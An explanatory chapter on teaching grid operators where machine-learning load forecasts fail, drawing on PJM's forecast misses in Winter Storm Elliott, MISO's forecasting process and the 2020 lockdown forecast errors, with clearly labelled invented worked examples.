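# Teaching grid operators where machine-learning tools fail

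## What an operating envelope is and why operators need to know it

A grid operator is the certified person in a control room who balances and secures an electricity grid in real time. Balancing means continuously matching generation to customer demand, because a grid stores very little energy. Securing means running the grid so that it could lose a line or a large generator without overloading what remains. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, gives these operators primary responsibility for real-time operation, according to a 2014 NERC petition.

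Many of a grid operator's decisions are about the hours ahead, so operators rely on forecasts of load (the total demand for electricity) and of wind and solar output. Many of these forecasts now come from machine-learning tools, which is software that turns inputs into a forecast or advice using a rule fitted to past data rather than written by hand. A few control rooms also have tools that advise on actions. Each tool is reliable only under conditions like those it was built on, and a bad forecast looks just like a good one on the screen. An operator who does not know the limits of those conditions has little way to tell that a load forecast is wrong until the actual load differs from it.

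### What a forecast decides

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid and the wholesale power market across the middle of North America. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) gives its size as 15 US states and Manitoba, 45 million people and roughly 2,000 generating units. Many large power stations need hours to start, so MISO has to choose units well before it knows the load they will serve.

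MISO commits generating units (orders them to be ready) in stages. It makes one round of commitments more than 16 hours ahead and another between 16 and four hours ahead, then takes a last look less than three hours ahead. After that, a market sets the units' output every five minutes (MISO, 2024). The early rounds use an hourly forecast that reaches seven days out, and the late ones use a forecast in five-minute steps that reaches six hours out. Automatic control then adjusts generation every four seconds to match actual load (Ross, *Regulation Reserve Forecasting at MISO*).

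If the load forecast is too low, MISO may commit too little generation and have to turn to emergency procedures, as MISO's *Energy and Operating Reserve Markets Business Practices Manual* (2022) warns. The region can then be short of power at an hour when only the fast-starting units can still help. A forecast that is too high wastes money, because MISO may commit too many units and then have to recover the cost of starting and running them through a charge known as uplift. Small misses in the five-minute forecast do little harm, because MISO keeps some generators on standby to absorb them.

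Larger errors quickly exceed that cushion. MISO estimates that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can throw the load forecast off by as much as 2,000 MW, with load most sensitive to temperature in summer. A worked example in MISO's manual assumes a load of 70,000 MW in one hour and a reserve of 1,600 MW against sudden losses of supply. Those figures are illustrative, and that reserve is not meant to cover forecast errors, but the load forecast error from a single degree could be larger than the whole reserve.

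Winter Storm Fern brought forecasting errors, unavailable units and low wind output at the same time, and MISO declared two maximum generation events on January 24, 2026, according to its *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026). The declarations let MISO run units in their emergency ranges, cut supply to customers who had agreed to it, and buy emergency power. Because the three problems coincided, the episode should not be attributed to forecasting errors alone.

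### How MISO's load forecast works

MISO feeds its load model with past load, live load, weather, the type of day and data that market participants submit. The weather inputs are temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover, minutes of sunshine and rain. A neural network combined with a linear regression turns all the inputs into a forecast. Staff can adjust the forecast by hand before it goes to customers, who send back comments. MISO updates the hourly forecast every 15 minutes and the five-minute forecast every five minutes.

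Linear regression is simpler than a neural network. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes it as finding the straight line that best fits past data, such as temperature and demand. A neural network fits a more flexible curve. It passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, and the weights determine how the curve bends.

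In both cases a computer chooses the weights from training data, the past examples to which engineers fit the tool. (The word "training" here has nothing to do with the training of operators.) For each past hour i, the data hold the inputs xᵢ and the load yᵢ that meters then recorded. With f(x; w) as the forecast that weights w produce from inputs x, a common method of fitting searches for the weights that make this average as small as possible:

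(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

The sum includes only the n past hours in the data. An hour of unprecedented cold adds no term, so the fitting does not correct the curve's errors at such temperatures.

Suppose a utility's load is 10,000 MW at 0 °C and rises by 100 MW for each degree of cold, and its records include no temperatures below −5 °C. A forecasting tool that fits a straight line to those records matches every past hour perfectly. Now suppose that below −5 °C, home heat pumps switch on electric backup heaters, and load rises by 200 MW per degree instead of 100. At −15 °C the tool predicts 11,500 MW, but the true load is 12,500 MW. Testing the tool against past records could not have revealed this 1,000 MW error. A neural network can fit a change in slope, but only if its training data include examples of it. Outside the range of those data, the shape of its curve is largely an accident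 of the fitting.

The same limit applies to choosing between forecasts by their track record. Under its manual, MISO collects a second seven-day forecast from the local utilities that balance each area, compares the two continuously, and uses whichever is more accurate. This is sensible on most days, but the forecast that was more accurate in recent conditions may not be more accurate after a sharp change.

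A person's knowledge of the tool therefore matters in the hand adjustment. *Temperature-load sensitivity study for adjusting MISO day-ahead load forecast* (2016) describes MISO operators who examined the output of commercial forecasting software every day and corrected the discrepancies they expected. The study measured how load responds to temperature to estimate how large those corrections should be. Elsewhere, someone other than the operator may make the correction. ISO New England, which runs the grid in that region, assigns its demand forecast to a dedicated forecaster, who uses a neural network and a method that looks for similar past days. An operator in that arrangement has to judge a forecast that a colleague may already have corrected.

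### Operating envelopes and failure conditions

Engineers borrowed the word "envelope" from aviation, where it means the speeds and altitudes within which an aircraft can safely fly. The operating envelope of a machine-learning tool is the range of conditions in which tests have shown that it performs as stated. To describe an envelope, a claim such as "accurate to within 2 percent" must include the temperatures, seasons and regions for which it holds.

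A forecast's average error can hide the conditions in which it fails. Suppose a load forecast misses by 1.7 percent on 355 days of the year and by 12 percent on the other ten. Its average error is just under 2 percent, which sounds excellent, but those ten days may well be the ones when the region is short of power. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative*, a programme at the electricity industry's research institute, finds that modern load forecasts are accurate on average but can perform poorly in extreme events. The remedy is to state accuracy separately for each kind of situation, which researchers call conditional reliability.

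A failure condition is a recognisable circumstance in which people know that a tool errs more than usual. This is narrower than being "outside the envelope", where there may be no evidence about the tool's performance and it may do well by luck. Operators can learn a failure condition by name and spot it from the desk, such as "colder than any day in the past ten winters". A statistical measure of how unusual the inputs are is of little help unless someone turns it into a sign like this. Most of the failure conditions that matter in control rooms fall into four groups: extreme weather, a changed relationship, missing or stale data, and unusual topology.

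Extreme weather gives the tool an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data, as in the backup heater example above. This is the easiest condition to anticipate because weather forecasters usually predict it a few days ahead. An operator should still distinguish it from an ordinary error in the weather forecast. If the day is three degrees hotter than predicted, even a flawless load model will produce a wrong load forecast, and the operator can catch the mistake by comparing the predicted temperature with a thermometer reading. If the heat is unprecedented but correctly predicted, the two temperatures will match and the load forecast may still be wrong.

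When the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, the inputs look normal but no longer predict the outcome as they did in the training data. Data centres are a current cause of this. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that data centre load follows the computing work being done rather than the weather or the time of day, the variables that grid forecasts have traditionally relied on. On a mild Tuesday morning in a district where a large data centre opened last month, every input is ordinary, yet the load may be hundreds of megawatts above the forecast. Live load readings help the tool catch up if the extra demand is steady, but help less if it jumps with the computing work. Checking the inputs alone would not reveal the problem, so the operator has to notice a run of errors in one direction or hear about the new customer.

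Missing or stale data means that an input has stopped arriving or stopped changing. MISO receives live load readings every two seconds, and a feed that freezes at its noon value can leave a plausible number on the screen well into the afternoon. Missing or stale data can also affect an operator's other tools through the state estimator, the program that computes the most likely present condition of the grid from imperfect measurements, because those tools start from its results. Software can catch some of these problems. Campbell describes a system at MISO that monitors the wind and solar forecasts it buys and switches vendors when a forecast is unstable, missing or poor, which in some cases avoided about 350 MW of error in the wind forecast.

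Topology is how the grid's lines, transformers and busbars (the heavy conductors that join circuits inside a substation) are connected. It changes whenever a crew takes a line out for repair or a storm brings one down. It hardly affects a forecast of total load, but it matters a great deal to a tool that advises which line to switch or which generator to turn down. Power spreads over whatever paths are open, so advice that suits the usual grid can overload a line when two others are out. There are far more possible combinations of outages than any set of past examples can cover.

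These conditions can also occur together. An ice storm may bring a record low temperature, knock out a weather station and bring down a line in the same night, and an operator who has learned to look for a single cause may stop looking after finding the first one.

The envelope also changes over time. Campbell says MISO's traditional way of forecasting load is no longer sustainable, citing rapid load growth, more renewable generation and greater uncertainty. A list of failure conditions that an operator learned three years ago may be out of date even if no one has changed the tool.

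### Trust, reliance and calibration

In research on people and automation, trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person believes that a tool will do its job. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's output. The two often go together, but an operator can trust a forecast and still check it every hour, or distrust it and accept it anyway at three in the morning because two alarms are sounding. A survey that asks operators whether they trust a tool therefore doesn't measure how they will use it.

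Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a tool and how reliable the tool is. Poor calibration can lead operators to rely on a tool too much or too little. Suppose a load forecast has been right all summer. On a day hotter than any in its training data, load is running 2,000 MW above the forecast by noon, but the operator trusts the forecast too much and leaves the evening's commitments unchanged. By late afternoon, it is too late to bring the slow-starting units online. The next month, the same operator overreacts to that mistake and adds 3,000 MW to every forecast, including those for mild October days, on which the tool has missed by a few hundred megawatts at most. The region then pays to run units it does not need, and the operator discards good information.

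An operator who trusts the forecast moderately every day will still make both mistakes. The operator should have trusted it more in October and less in the heat, and adjusting trust this way requires knowing the conditions in which the forecast fails.

The tool's owner can provide some of this help. Campbell describes a model at MISO that rates the uncertainty of each hour as low, medium or high, then rates the day by either its peak hour or its number of uncertain hours. On March 16, 2026, the peak hour rated only medium, but nine other hours rated high, and MISO rated the day high. Operators can use such a rating to see when to doubt a forecast, which they can't do with a single number for load. But the rating also comes from a model, which has its own operating envelope. MISO judges that this model performed well in Winter Storm Enzo and expects a redesigned version to build trust in it.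 More trust will help only to the extent that the ratings are accurate on the days that matter.

### Certification and the training standard

Operators in North America qualify for the job by passing a NERC examination and holding a valid certificate. A separate standard, NERC's *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training*, requires the organisations that run control rooms to take a systematic approach to developing and delivering operator training. In practice, this means a cycle of analysing the tasks of the job, designing training for them, delivering it and evaluating the result. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator whose approval makes NERC's standards binding, approved this second version in June 2014. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) describes it as extending PER-005-1 to cover staff who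 support real-time operations as well as those who perform them.

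## Extreme weather: PJM's load forecast in Winter Storm Elliott

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. More than 65 million people live in that area, according to *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024), by PJM staff members Wu, Walter and Giacomoni. In late December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott carried Arctic air across the region. PJM's forecasts of peak load were about 9,000 MW too low on both December 23 and December 24.

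PJM got through both days without cutting off customers, but several grid operators to its south together disconnected more than 5,400 MW, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). This was the largest deliberate cut on record in the Eastern Interconnection, the network that links most of eastern North America. PJM reviewed its own conduct in its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), and the two reviews together show how a good forecasting process can fail.

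### How PJM builds its forecast

PJM buys hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations from three vendors, starting six days ahead. It averages the three, giving more weight to the vendors that have recently done better. A group of load models then forecasts load from the weather, the day of the week and a holiday marker. PJM fits these models to three years of past data.

In a set of explanatory slides, PJM (2023) describes eight of its 15 load-forecasting models. Some are neural networks, including one that uses temperature, one that uses an index in place of temperature, and two designed for sudden weather changes. Others search for past days with similar weather, and one of these gives the operator a list of such days to choose from. The rest are blends. PJM combines the forecasts into a weighted average, which extends seven days ahead and is updated every hour.

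The slides also include a table showing which models suit normal days, holidays, drastic weather changes, extreme temperatures, and high humidity or wind. This is a rough form of conditional reliability that an operator can use to decide which model to trust on a given day. The table has no column for combinations of conditions, but Elliott brought a holiday, a drastic weather change, extreme cold and high wind in one weekend.

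Support staff and operators, whom PJM calls dispatchers, make the final adjustments to the load forecast. Support staff compare the next day's weather with each model's known strengths and biases, then recommend changes to the dispatchers. The two groups agree on a forecast, and dispatchers keep adjusting it during their shift. Holidays get extra attention because schools and businesses close. At least two days ahead, PJM's staff check how the models erred on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any recurring error.

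PJM makes its five-minute forecast by drawing a smooth curve from the latest measured loads into the hourly forecast, so the curve follows the meter readings for the first few minutes and the models in later hours. An operator who sees the five-minute forecast tracking load well therefore learns little about the accuracy of the evening forecast.

PJM's load forecasting works on ordinary days. PJM aims to keep the error in its daily peak forecast within 3 percent, and between December 1 and December 23, 2022, it missed that target on only one day, according to FERC and NERC.

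### December 23 and 24, 2022

The cold was expected. On December 14, nine days ahead, the National Weather Service flagged a high risk of much colder weather than normal. PJM's forecasters warned its dispatchers about blizzards and extreme cold on December 19 and held a meeting that day about the holiday forecasts. From December 21 to 23, they worked on site and met the dispatchers daily to help adjust the forecasts.

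PJM's review gives an early and a final forecast for each day's peak:

| Day | Early forecast (MW) | Final forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Final miss (MW) | Miss as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23 | 124,600 | 126,968 | 136,010 | 9,042 | 6.6% |
| December 24 | 124,000 | 121,723 | 131,113 | 9,390 | 7.2% |

The actual figures include the load that some customers shed at PJM's request, so they estimate what demand would have been without that help. (Another passage in the review puts the evening peak on December 24 at about 136,000 MW. This is probably a slip, since the review's own figure for the hour ending at 17:00 is 120,183 MW.)

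On December 22, staff and dispatchers raised the forecast for December 23 by about 2,400 MW. This was the right direction, but the increase needed to be almost five times as large. The forecast for December 24 moved in the wrong direction, ending about 2,300 MW below its preliminary value. The models, which update hourly, may have caused some of that drop, but the forecasters' reasoning also favored a lower forecast. When they assessed December 24 the day before, load was running below forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so.

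In hindsight, another explanation is that the cold front was still crossing the region. PJM's load that day resembled a summer day's, low in the morning and climbing from then on. It was 88,237 MW in the hour ending at 5:00, 115,048 MW by 13:00 and 130,856 MW by 18:00. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reported from PJM's analysis that temperatures fell 29 °F in 12 hours, the steepest drop in a decade. A forecast that was too high before the front arrived was poor evidence about the hours after it. At 5:45 that morning, PJM's forecast for 8:00 on December 24 was 119,745 MW, which was 8.62 percent too low, according to slides by Paul Sotkiewicz on PJM's performance.

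Load normally falls after midnight, which lets PJM pump water uphill into storage reservoirs and release it to generate power for the morning peak. On December 24, the lowest overnight load was about 40,000 MW higher than on any other December 24 in the previous decade, and PJM had too little spare generation to refill the reservoirs.

PJM's operators had planned cautiously, starting December 23 with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity against a forecast peak of about 127,000 MW. By mid-morning they had to call on synchronised reserves, which are generators already connected to the grid that can raise their output quickly. They did this five times in two days. In the late afternoon they cut exports to neighbours and borrowed up to 1,500 MW of reserves from the Northeast. At 17:30 they ordered generators to run above their normal maximum output and called on customers who had agreed to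 reduce their use. They expected 4,336 MW of reductions and got roughly 1,100 MW.

Shortly before midnight PJM asked the public to save electricity. At 7:15 the next morning it warned that it might have to lower the voltage across the system, the last step before cutting off customers. It never had to lower the voltage.

Forced outages were a bigger problem for PJM than the load forecast. The 158,000 MW of capacity would still have exceeded the actual peak on December 23 by about 22,000 MW. But forced outages at power stations rose from 13,449 MW in the hour ending at 5:00 to 33,040 MW in the hour ending at 18:00, and reached about 46,000 MW the next morning. In 92 percent of cases, the owners gave PJM less than an hour's notice or none. A better load forecast would not have prevented the emergency, but it would have helped slightly. For example, PJM might have called about 3,000 MW of slow-starting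 units that it could no longer call by the evening of December 23.

### What the reviews blame

PJM attributes the forecast error mainly to the extreme weather and the holiday. The weather factors included severe cold, blizzard conditions, the speed of the temperature drop and how early in the winter the storm came. The data behind the models ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included no comparable cold. Christmas Eve also fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016. PJM concluded that there was very little history of such weather and such a holiday occurring together. It did not estimate how much of the error each one caused, and one weekend is not enough data to separate them.

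The Christmas holiday made PJM's forecast worse because of the correction that people and models applied for it. Holidays usually lower demand, so this one probably did not push the load up. In previous years PJM had tended to forecast too much load over Christmas, and its staff had changed their process to fix this. The change suited ordinary Christmases, but in severe cold, households that stay home keep their heating on all day, and the usual drop in demand may largely disappear.

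FERC and NERC found the same pattern across the region. They examined 64 peak-load forecasts for eight grid operators, made one to four days ahead of December 23 and 24. Only eight were too high. The average error was 11.25 percent for December 23 and 8.51 percent for December 24. Forecasts generally improved as the day came closer, so it would be unfair to compare these averages directly with the errors in PJM's final forecasts. Even so, PJM's errors were not unusually large compared with its neighbours'.

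FERC and NERC list errors in the weather forecast as a possible cause of the inaccurate load forecasts. Engineers can test for this with a backcast, rerunning the load model with the temperatures that actually occurred. Grid operators that ran backcasts found that their load forecasts were still wrong. PJM's measurements of ordinary weekdays also suggest that temperature error alone could not explain its miss. Load there is most sensitive to temperature on hot days, when it rises by about 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit. Even at that rate, a 9,000 MW miss would require a temperature error of about three and a half degrees across the whole region, and on a cold day it would require more.

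Part of the remainder probably came from heating equipment in severe cold. According to FERC and NERC, hourly demand from a home with a heat pump can be up to four times as high at −10 °F as at 32 °F. This is the real counterpart of the backup-heater effect in the previous section's example. A fast drop in temperature raises demand further, because heating units that normally switch on and off have to run constantly to keep a house at the same temperature.

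PJM's staff checked the figures for electric heating and found no shift towards it large enough to explain the error, so a surge of newly installed heaters is an unlikely cause. The check does not settle how existing heaters behave at temperatures absent from the models' training data.

Models can also fail when they assume extreme weather will come at a particular time of year. For its winter planning, the Tennessee Valley Authority, PJM's neighbour to the south-west, used models that were fitted to three years of data and assumed the most extreme cold would come in January. Elliott arrived in December, two days after the winter solstice.

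### Why fitted models fail at extremes

Three years of hourly data contain about 26,000 hours. A two-day cold snap supplies 48 of them, or about 0.2 percent of the hours in the average error that training minimizes. A model can be badly wrong in those hours and still score almost as well as one that gets them right. The same three years contain three Christmas Eves, none of them on a Saturday. Older data would add cold days but describe a grid with different customers and appliances, which is one reason engineers keep the window short. A three-year window excluded PJM's winter record at the time of Elliott, 143,225 MW in February 2015.

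Some methods have a further limit built into their arithmetic. A decision tree sorts past days by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature was below −6 °C, until each group holds only a few similar days. Its forecast for a new day is the average load of the group where that day lands. A random forest averages many such trees. Forecasting from similar past days works in much the same way, and all of these methods can be written as

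f(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with every wᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ(x) = 1

Here yᵢ is the load on past day i, and wᵢ(x) is the weight the method gives that day when the new conditions are x. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so the forecast can't exceed the highest load among the days that receive weight. PJM's record load, 165,563 MW, is far above anything in Elliott, but the day it was set would be a poor match for a cold December evening, so the practical limit is the highest load among the days the method treats as similar.

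Boosted trees, a popular variant, add up many small corrections, so they can forecast somewhat above the highest recorded load. Their forecast still goes flat past the outermost threshold. If no past day was colder than −8 °C, they give the same answer for −10 °C as for −20 °C. Where PJM describes a model's type, it is a neural network or a pattern-matching method rather than a tree. Neural networks do not have this ceiling, but the data does not constrain their forecasts at such temperatures either.

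Blending the models only partly helps. A weighted average of their forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest, so it is too low whenever all of them are.

Error bands can fail for a similar reason. To set a band's width, engineers commonly take past days that they did not use for fitting, record how far the forecast missed on each, and choose a width that would have covered the actual load on, say, 95 percent of them. Out of 1,000 days, the load may then fall outside the band on 50. The procedure allows those to be the 50 coldest days, so a band that covers 95 percent of days overall can still be useless in a storm.

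An invented example combines these effects. On winter working days, a small utility's load peaks at 8,000 MW at 0 °C, and the peak rises by 100 MW for each degree below that. The coldest day in its records was −8 °C, with a load of 8,800 MW. The holidays in its records were all mild, and their load was 600 MW lower than on a working day at the same temperature. The weather forecast for Christmas Eve is −16 °C, which proves exactly right.

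The utility runs two models. One is a random forest whose coldest group contains the days between −6 °C and −8 °C. Its training data includes too few holidays for it to treat them separately, so it forecasts that group's average load, 8,700 MW. The other is a straight line that extrapolates correctly to 9,600 MW for a working day. Subtracting the usual 600 MW for the holiday gives 9,000 MW. The average of the two forecasts is 8,850 MW. On past days, 95 percent of errors were within 200 MW, so the operator's screen shows a range of 8,650 to 9,050 MW.

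In the bitter cold, families stay in and heat their homes, so the holiday lowers load by only 100 MW. The true peak is 9,500 MW, which is 450 MW above the top of the band. The forecast is 650 MW too low, an error of 6.8 percent. An operator who compared the two models would find a reassuring difference of only 300 MW, but their forecasts are close because neither model had any data on a very cold holiday.

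The weather forecast that feeds such models may have the same weakness. Traditional weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics, but a machine-learning weather model is fitted to decades of past weather, so a record-breaking day is an out-of-distribution input. If its forecast of an unprecedented low is too mild because it is biased towards familiar temperatures, the load model starts with that error and may add its own in the same direction. An operator therefore needs to know how the weather model performs on record days, if the vendor has tested this. Comparing several vendors' forecasts, as PJM does, is a weaker check if their models were all fitted to the same archive.

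### What changed afterwards

By the time it published its review in July 2023, PJM had hired an independent party to look for improvements to its load forecasting. It was also reviewing its procedures to find conditions that should trigger extra reserves ahead of an operating day. In October 2023, it told its members that it was preparing to carry out the joint inquiry's recommendations, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info*. The forecasting slides from the same month list dispatcher training first among ways to reduce forecast error but don't describe its content.

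FERC and NERC concluded that grid operators should prepare for a wider range of outcomes, including loads, several days before extreme cold. This would help even if the forecast did not improve, because it changes how many power stations are ready when the forecast is wrong. Forecasting errors remain a problem. MISO made them during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, though they cannot be compared directly with PJM's without a breakdown by load, wind and hour.

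### What operators could have learned beforehand

PJM's operators already knew that the extreme weather made the load forecast uncertain, and they held extra reserves partly for that reason, but they didn't know which way the forecast would be wrong. Before the storm, PJM could have taught them a rule along these lines: if tomorrow will be colder than any day in the models' data, operators should expect the load forecast to be too low, and should not apply the usual holiday reduction or lower the forecast because of errors made before the cold arrives. To use the rule, an operator needs to know the coldest temperature in the data, which the forecasting team could easily supply.

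The rule had some basis at the time. After the Texas blackouts of February 2021, FERC and NERC had advised grid operators to have staff who understood how weather affects load, including the effect of backup heating. The physics of heating also gives a reason to expect forecasts to be too low in severe cold. Louisville Gas and Electric with Kentucky Utilities, and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, already added a fixed amount to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the smallest average errors of the eight for December 24. Two utilities on one day are weak evidence, and they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the added amount.

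Before Elliott, PJM's holiday forecasts had tended to be too high, so an operator who followed the rule on every cold holiday would sometimes pay for power stations that weren't needed. The rule makes sense only when temperatures are outside the range of the models' training data, and operators would need practice in telling a merely cold day from one colder than any in that data.

Operators could not have worked out the size of the error from a rule. PJM staff were right to raise the December 23 forecast, but they raised it by 2,400 MW when it needed to rise by 11,400 MW, and they had no comparable day to estimate that from. Even with a perfect load forecast, operators would not have known that tens of thousands of megawatts of generation were about to fail, most of it with less than an hour's notice.

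## A changed relationship: load forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

Operators could see Winter Storm Elliott coming in the weather forecast, but they had no such warning when load forecasts failed in spring 2020. Temperature, hour and day of the week all stayed within their usual range. Governments closed workplaces and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19, and electricity demand fell. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) cites studies that put the drop at 14 percent in Ontario in April and 13.5 percent in Spain under lockdown.

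### Why the inputs looked normal

PJM's load models use the weather, the calendar, the hour and past load patterns, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*. Three years of training data contain plenty of hours like 6 p.m. on a mild Tuesday in late March, so such an hour would pass an input check, which tests whether each input lies within the range found in the training data.

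None of those inputs records whether offices are open. The day of the week served as a proxy, because nearly every Tuesday in the training data was a working day. Under lockdown, a Tuesday no longer meant that people had gone to work. PJM's *Estimated Impact of COVID-19 on Daily Peak and Energy* (2020) plots weekday peak load against temperature for 2017 to 2019 and for the days since March 23, 2020. A chart like this is a good way to show trainees a changed relationship, because peak load on a day with a familiar temperature can fall well below the usual range.

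Some models also take recent load as an input, and that input did change. It would still have passed a range check, because the daily shape of load in France and Italy moved towards that of a Saturday, and Saturday loads are within the normal range. Only a check that compared load with the day of the week might have detected the change, by flagging a Saturday's load on a Tuesday.

### Errors before and during lockdown

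ISO New England's average forecast error was 1.57 percent in January 2020 and 1.54 percent in February, according to the *NEPOOL Participants Committee Report* by its chief operating officer (Chadalavada, 2020). The error rose to 2.60 percent in March, 2.58 percent in April and 2.49 percent in May, against a goal of 1.80 percent through April and 2.00 percent in May. The March average includes two fairly normal weeks, since demand only began to drop in the third. Forecasters were also correcting the forecast by hand, so the uncorrected models probably did worse.

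Tomich (2020) reported in April, in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*, that MISO and PJM had also acknowledged larger forecast errors. MISO was forecasting too much load. Its weekday morning peak had moved from about 8 a.m. towards lunchtime and its evening peak had disappeared, so the forecast could be wrong about the time of the peak as well as its size.

Britain is an apparent counterexample, because its day-ahead forecasts beat their benchmark in April and May. National Grid ESO, which ran the grid, reported an average error of 598 MW in April against a benchmark of 654 MW, and credited its preparations (National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020)). In May the error was 535 MW against a benchmark of 546 MW. But the benchmark is in megawatts and load had fallen, so as a share of load the April error may have been no better than the benchmark.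 The volume of energy over which the company spreads its balancing costs was 30.2 TWh in April, while its March 13 forecast had been 35.3 TWh, about 17 percent too high. That month-ahead error suggests that the day-ahead forecasts held up because forecasters could keep correcting them from the latest readings.

### The French experiment

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several ways of adapting a load model. They worked at EDF, the country's main electricity provider, rather than at the grid operator. Their starting point was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input:

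load = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d) + ε

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is a fitted curve and ε is the leftover error. The inputs included the day of the week, the time of year, temperature, and the load one day and one week earlier. A separate model was fitted for each half-hour of the day, on data from January 2012 to August 2019. The models used measured temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in the weather forecast do not affect the results.

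Average percentage errors were as follows:

| Method | Sept 1, 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Standard model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Adjustment copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Updating filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Updating filter with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
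| Model fine-tuned on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted blend of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error more than tripled, and the model kept forecasting too much load.

The updating filter, known as a Kalman filter, keeps the fitted curves but gives each one a multiplier, θ. After every observation it moves the multipliers in proportion to the latest miss:

new θ = old θ + K × (actual load − forecast load)

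K increases with the uncertainty that the filter's settings assign to the current multipliers. After years of stable data K is small, so the filter adapts slowly. For the version with a break, the researchers sharply raised the uncertainty at the start of lockdown, which made K jump. Adding the break to another version of the filter, which otherwise assumed constant multipliers, cut the first month's error from 4.81 to 2.79 percent. The only new information this required was the lockdown's start date, which was public.

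Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights and adjusts them in a limited number of small steps to fit the new data better. Only the weights on past load changed noticeably. The weight linking Monday's load to Sunday's fell, and the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose, because the old model expected a jump on Monday and a drop on Saturday that no longer came. Without fine-tuning, the old model would tend to forecast too much load on Mondays and could forecast too little on Saturdays. An operator looking for a run of errors in one direction should therefore check weekdays separately from weekends.

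Italy locked down a week before France, so the researchers also applied the Italian adjustment to the French forecast, scaled to French load. On the first two days, its typical error (root mean square, which gives large misses more weight) was 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the standard model. By the second period it was almost twice as bad as making no adjustment, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

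The Saturday method was less accurate than the standard model in every period, yet including it in the blend cut the first month's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. It forecast too little load while the others forecast too much, so the errors partly cancelled.

These forecasts were tested on recorded data after the event, and no control room relied on them. Obst and colleagues note that experts had to correct the models' output in the first weeks of the lockdown.

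### What forecasters at the grid operators did

Forecasters first had to work out how much of the error came from the lockdown. The New York grid operator ran backcasts with models fitted only to data through February and subtracted the results from actual load (NYISO 2020). The difference reflected the virus, the economy and anything else unrelated to weather. ISO New England (2020) did the same and also tracked its forecast error daily and as a rolling seven-day figure. California's operator knew the normal range of its model's error after removing weather error, and it detected the lockdown's effect when the error moved outside that range (CAISO, *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets*, 2020).

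Operators used cruder methods to correct their forecasts. ISO New England's forecasters started with the demand they would normally expect and adjusted it based on what they had seen in recent days and weeks, according to ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Britain's operator mainly extrapolated the most recent week for its longer-range forecasts, as a member of its control-centre staff told the energy supplier npower Business Solutions in *Managing energy demand over lockdown*. *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020) describes how New York's forecasters ran a separate "COVID model" alongside their production model.

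RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast* reports that PJM tried to keep all pandemic data out of its near-term forecasting algorithm, because lockdown data in the training set could distort forecasts for years after people had gone back to work.

### How many days an operator needs

In an invented example, a utility's evening peak in spring is about 10,000 MW. On ordinary days its forecast errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 200 MW. On a Monday the region's offices close, and load drops about 300 MW below the usual level for the weather and calendar. Every day still passes the input check, because temperatures stay within the training data's range of −8 to 34 °C.

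The operator tracks the average error since Monday. If errors on different days are independent, the average over n days has a standard deviation of 200/√n. A sensible alarm limit is three times that, 600/√n, because the average would rarely exceed it by chance alone.

| Day | Temperature (°C) | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Average error so far (MW) | Limit (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
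| Monday | 11 | 10,000 | 9,620 | +380 | 380 | 600 |
| Tuesday | 13 | 9,900 | 9,750 | +150 | 265 | 424 |
| Wednesday | 9 | 10,100 | 9,680 | +420 | 317 | 346 |
| Thursday | 12 | 9,950 | 9,680 | +270 | 305 | 300 |
| Friday | 10 | 10,050 | 9,720 | +330 | 310 | 268 |

The average crosses the limit on Thursday, the fourth day, though no single error is remarkable. If the errors follow a bell curve, an operator who reacted only to a daily error above 600 MW would wait about 15 days on average before reacting.

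This operator started counting on Monday because the closures were in the news. A rolling seven-day average needs no starting date but is slower. Its limit would be 227 MW. If the earlier errors cancelled out, the average would be 221 MW on Friday and would probably pass the limit over the weekend.

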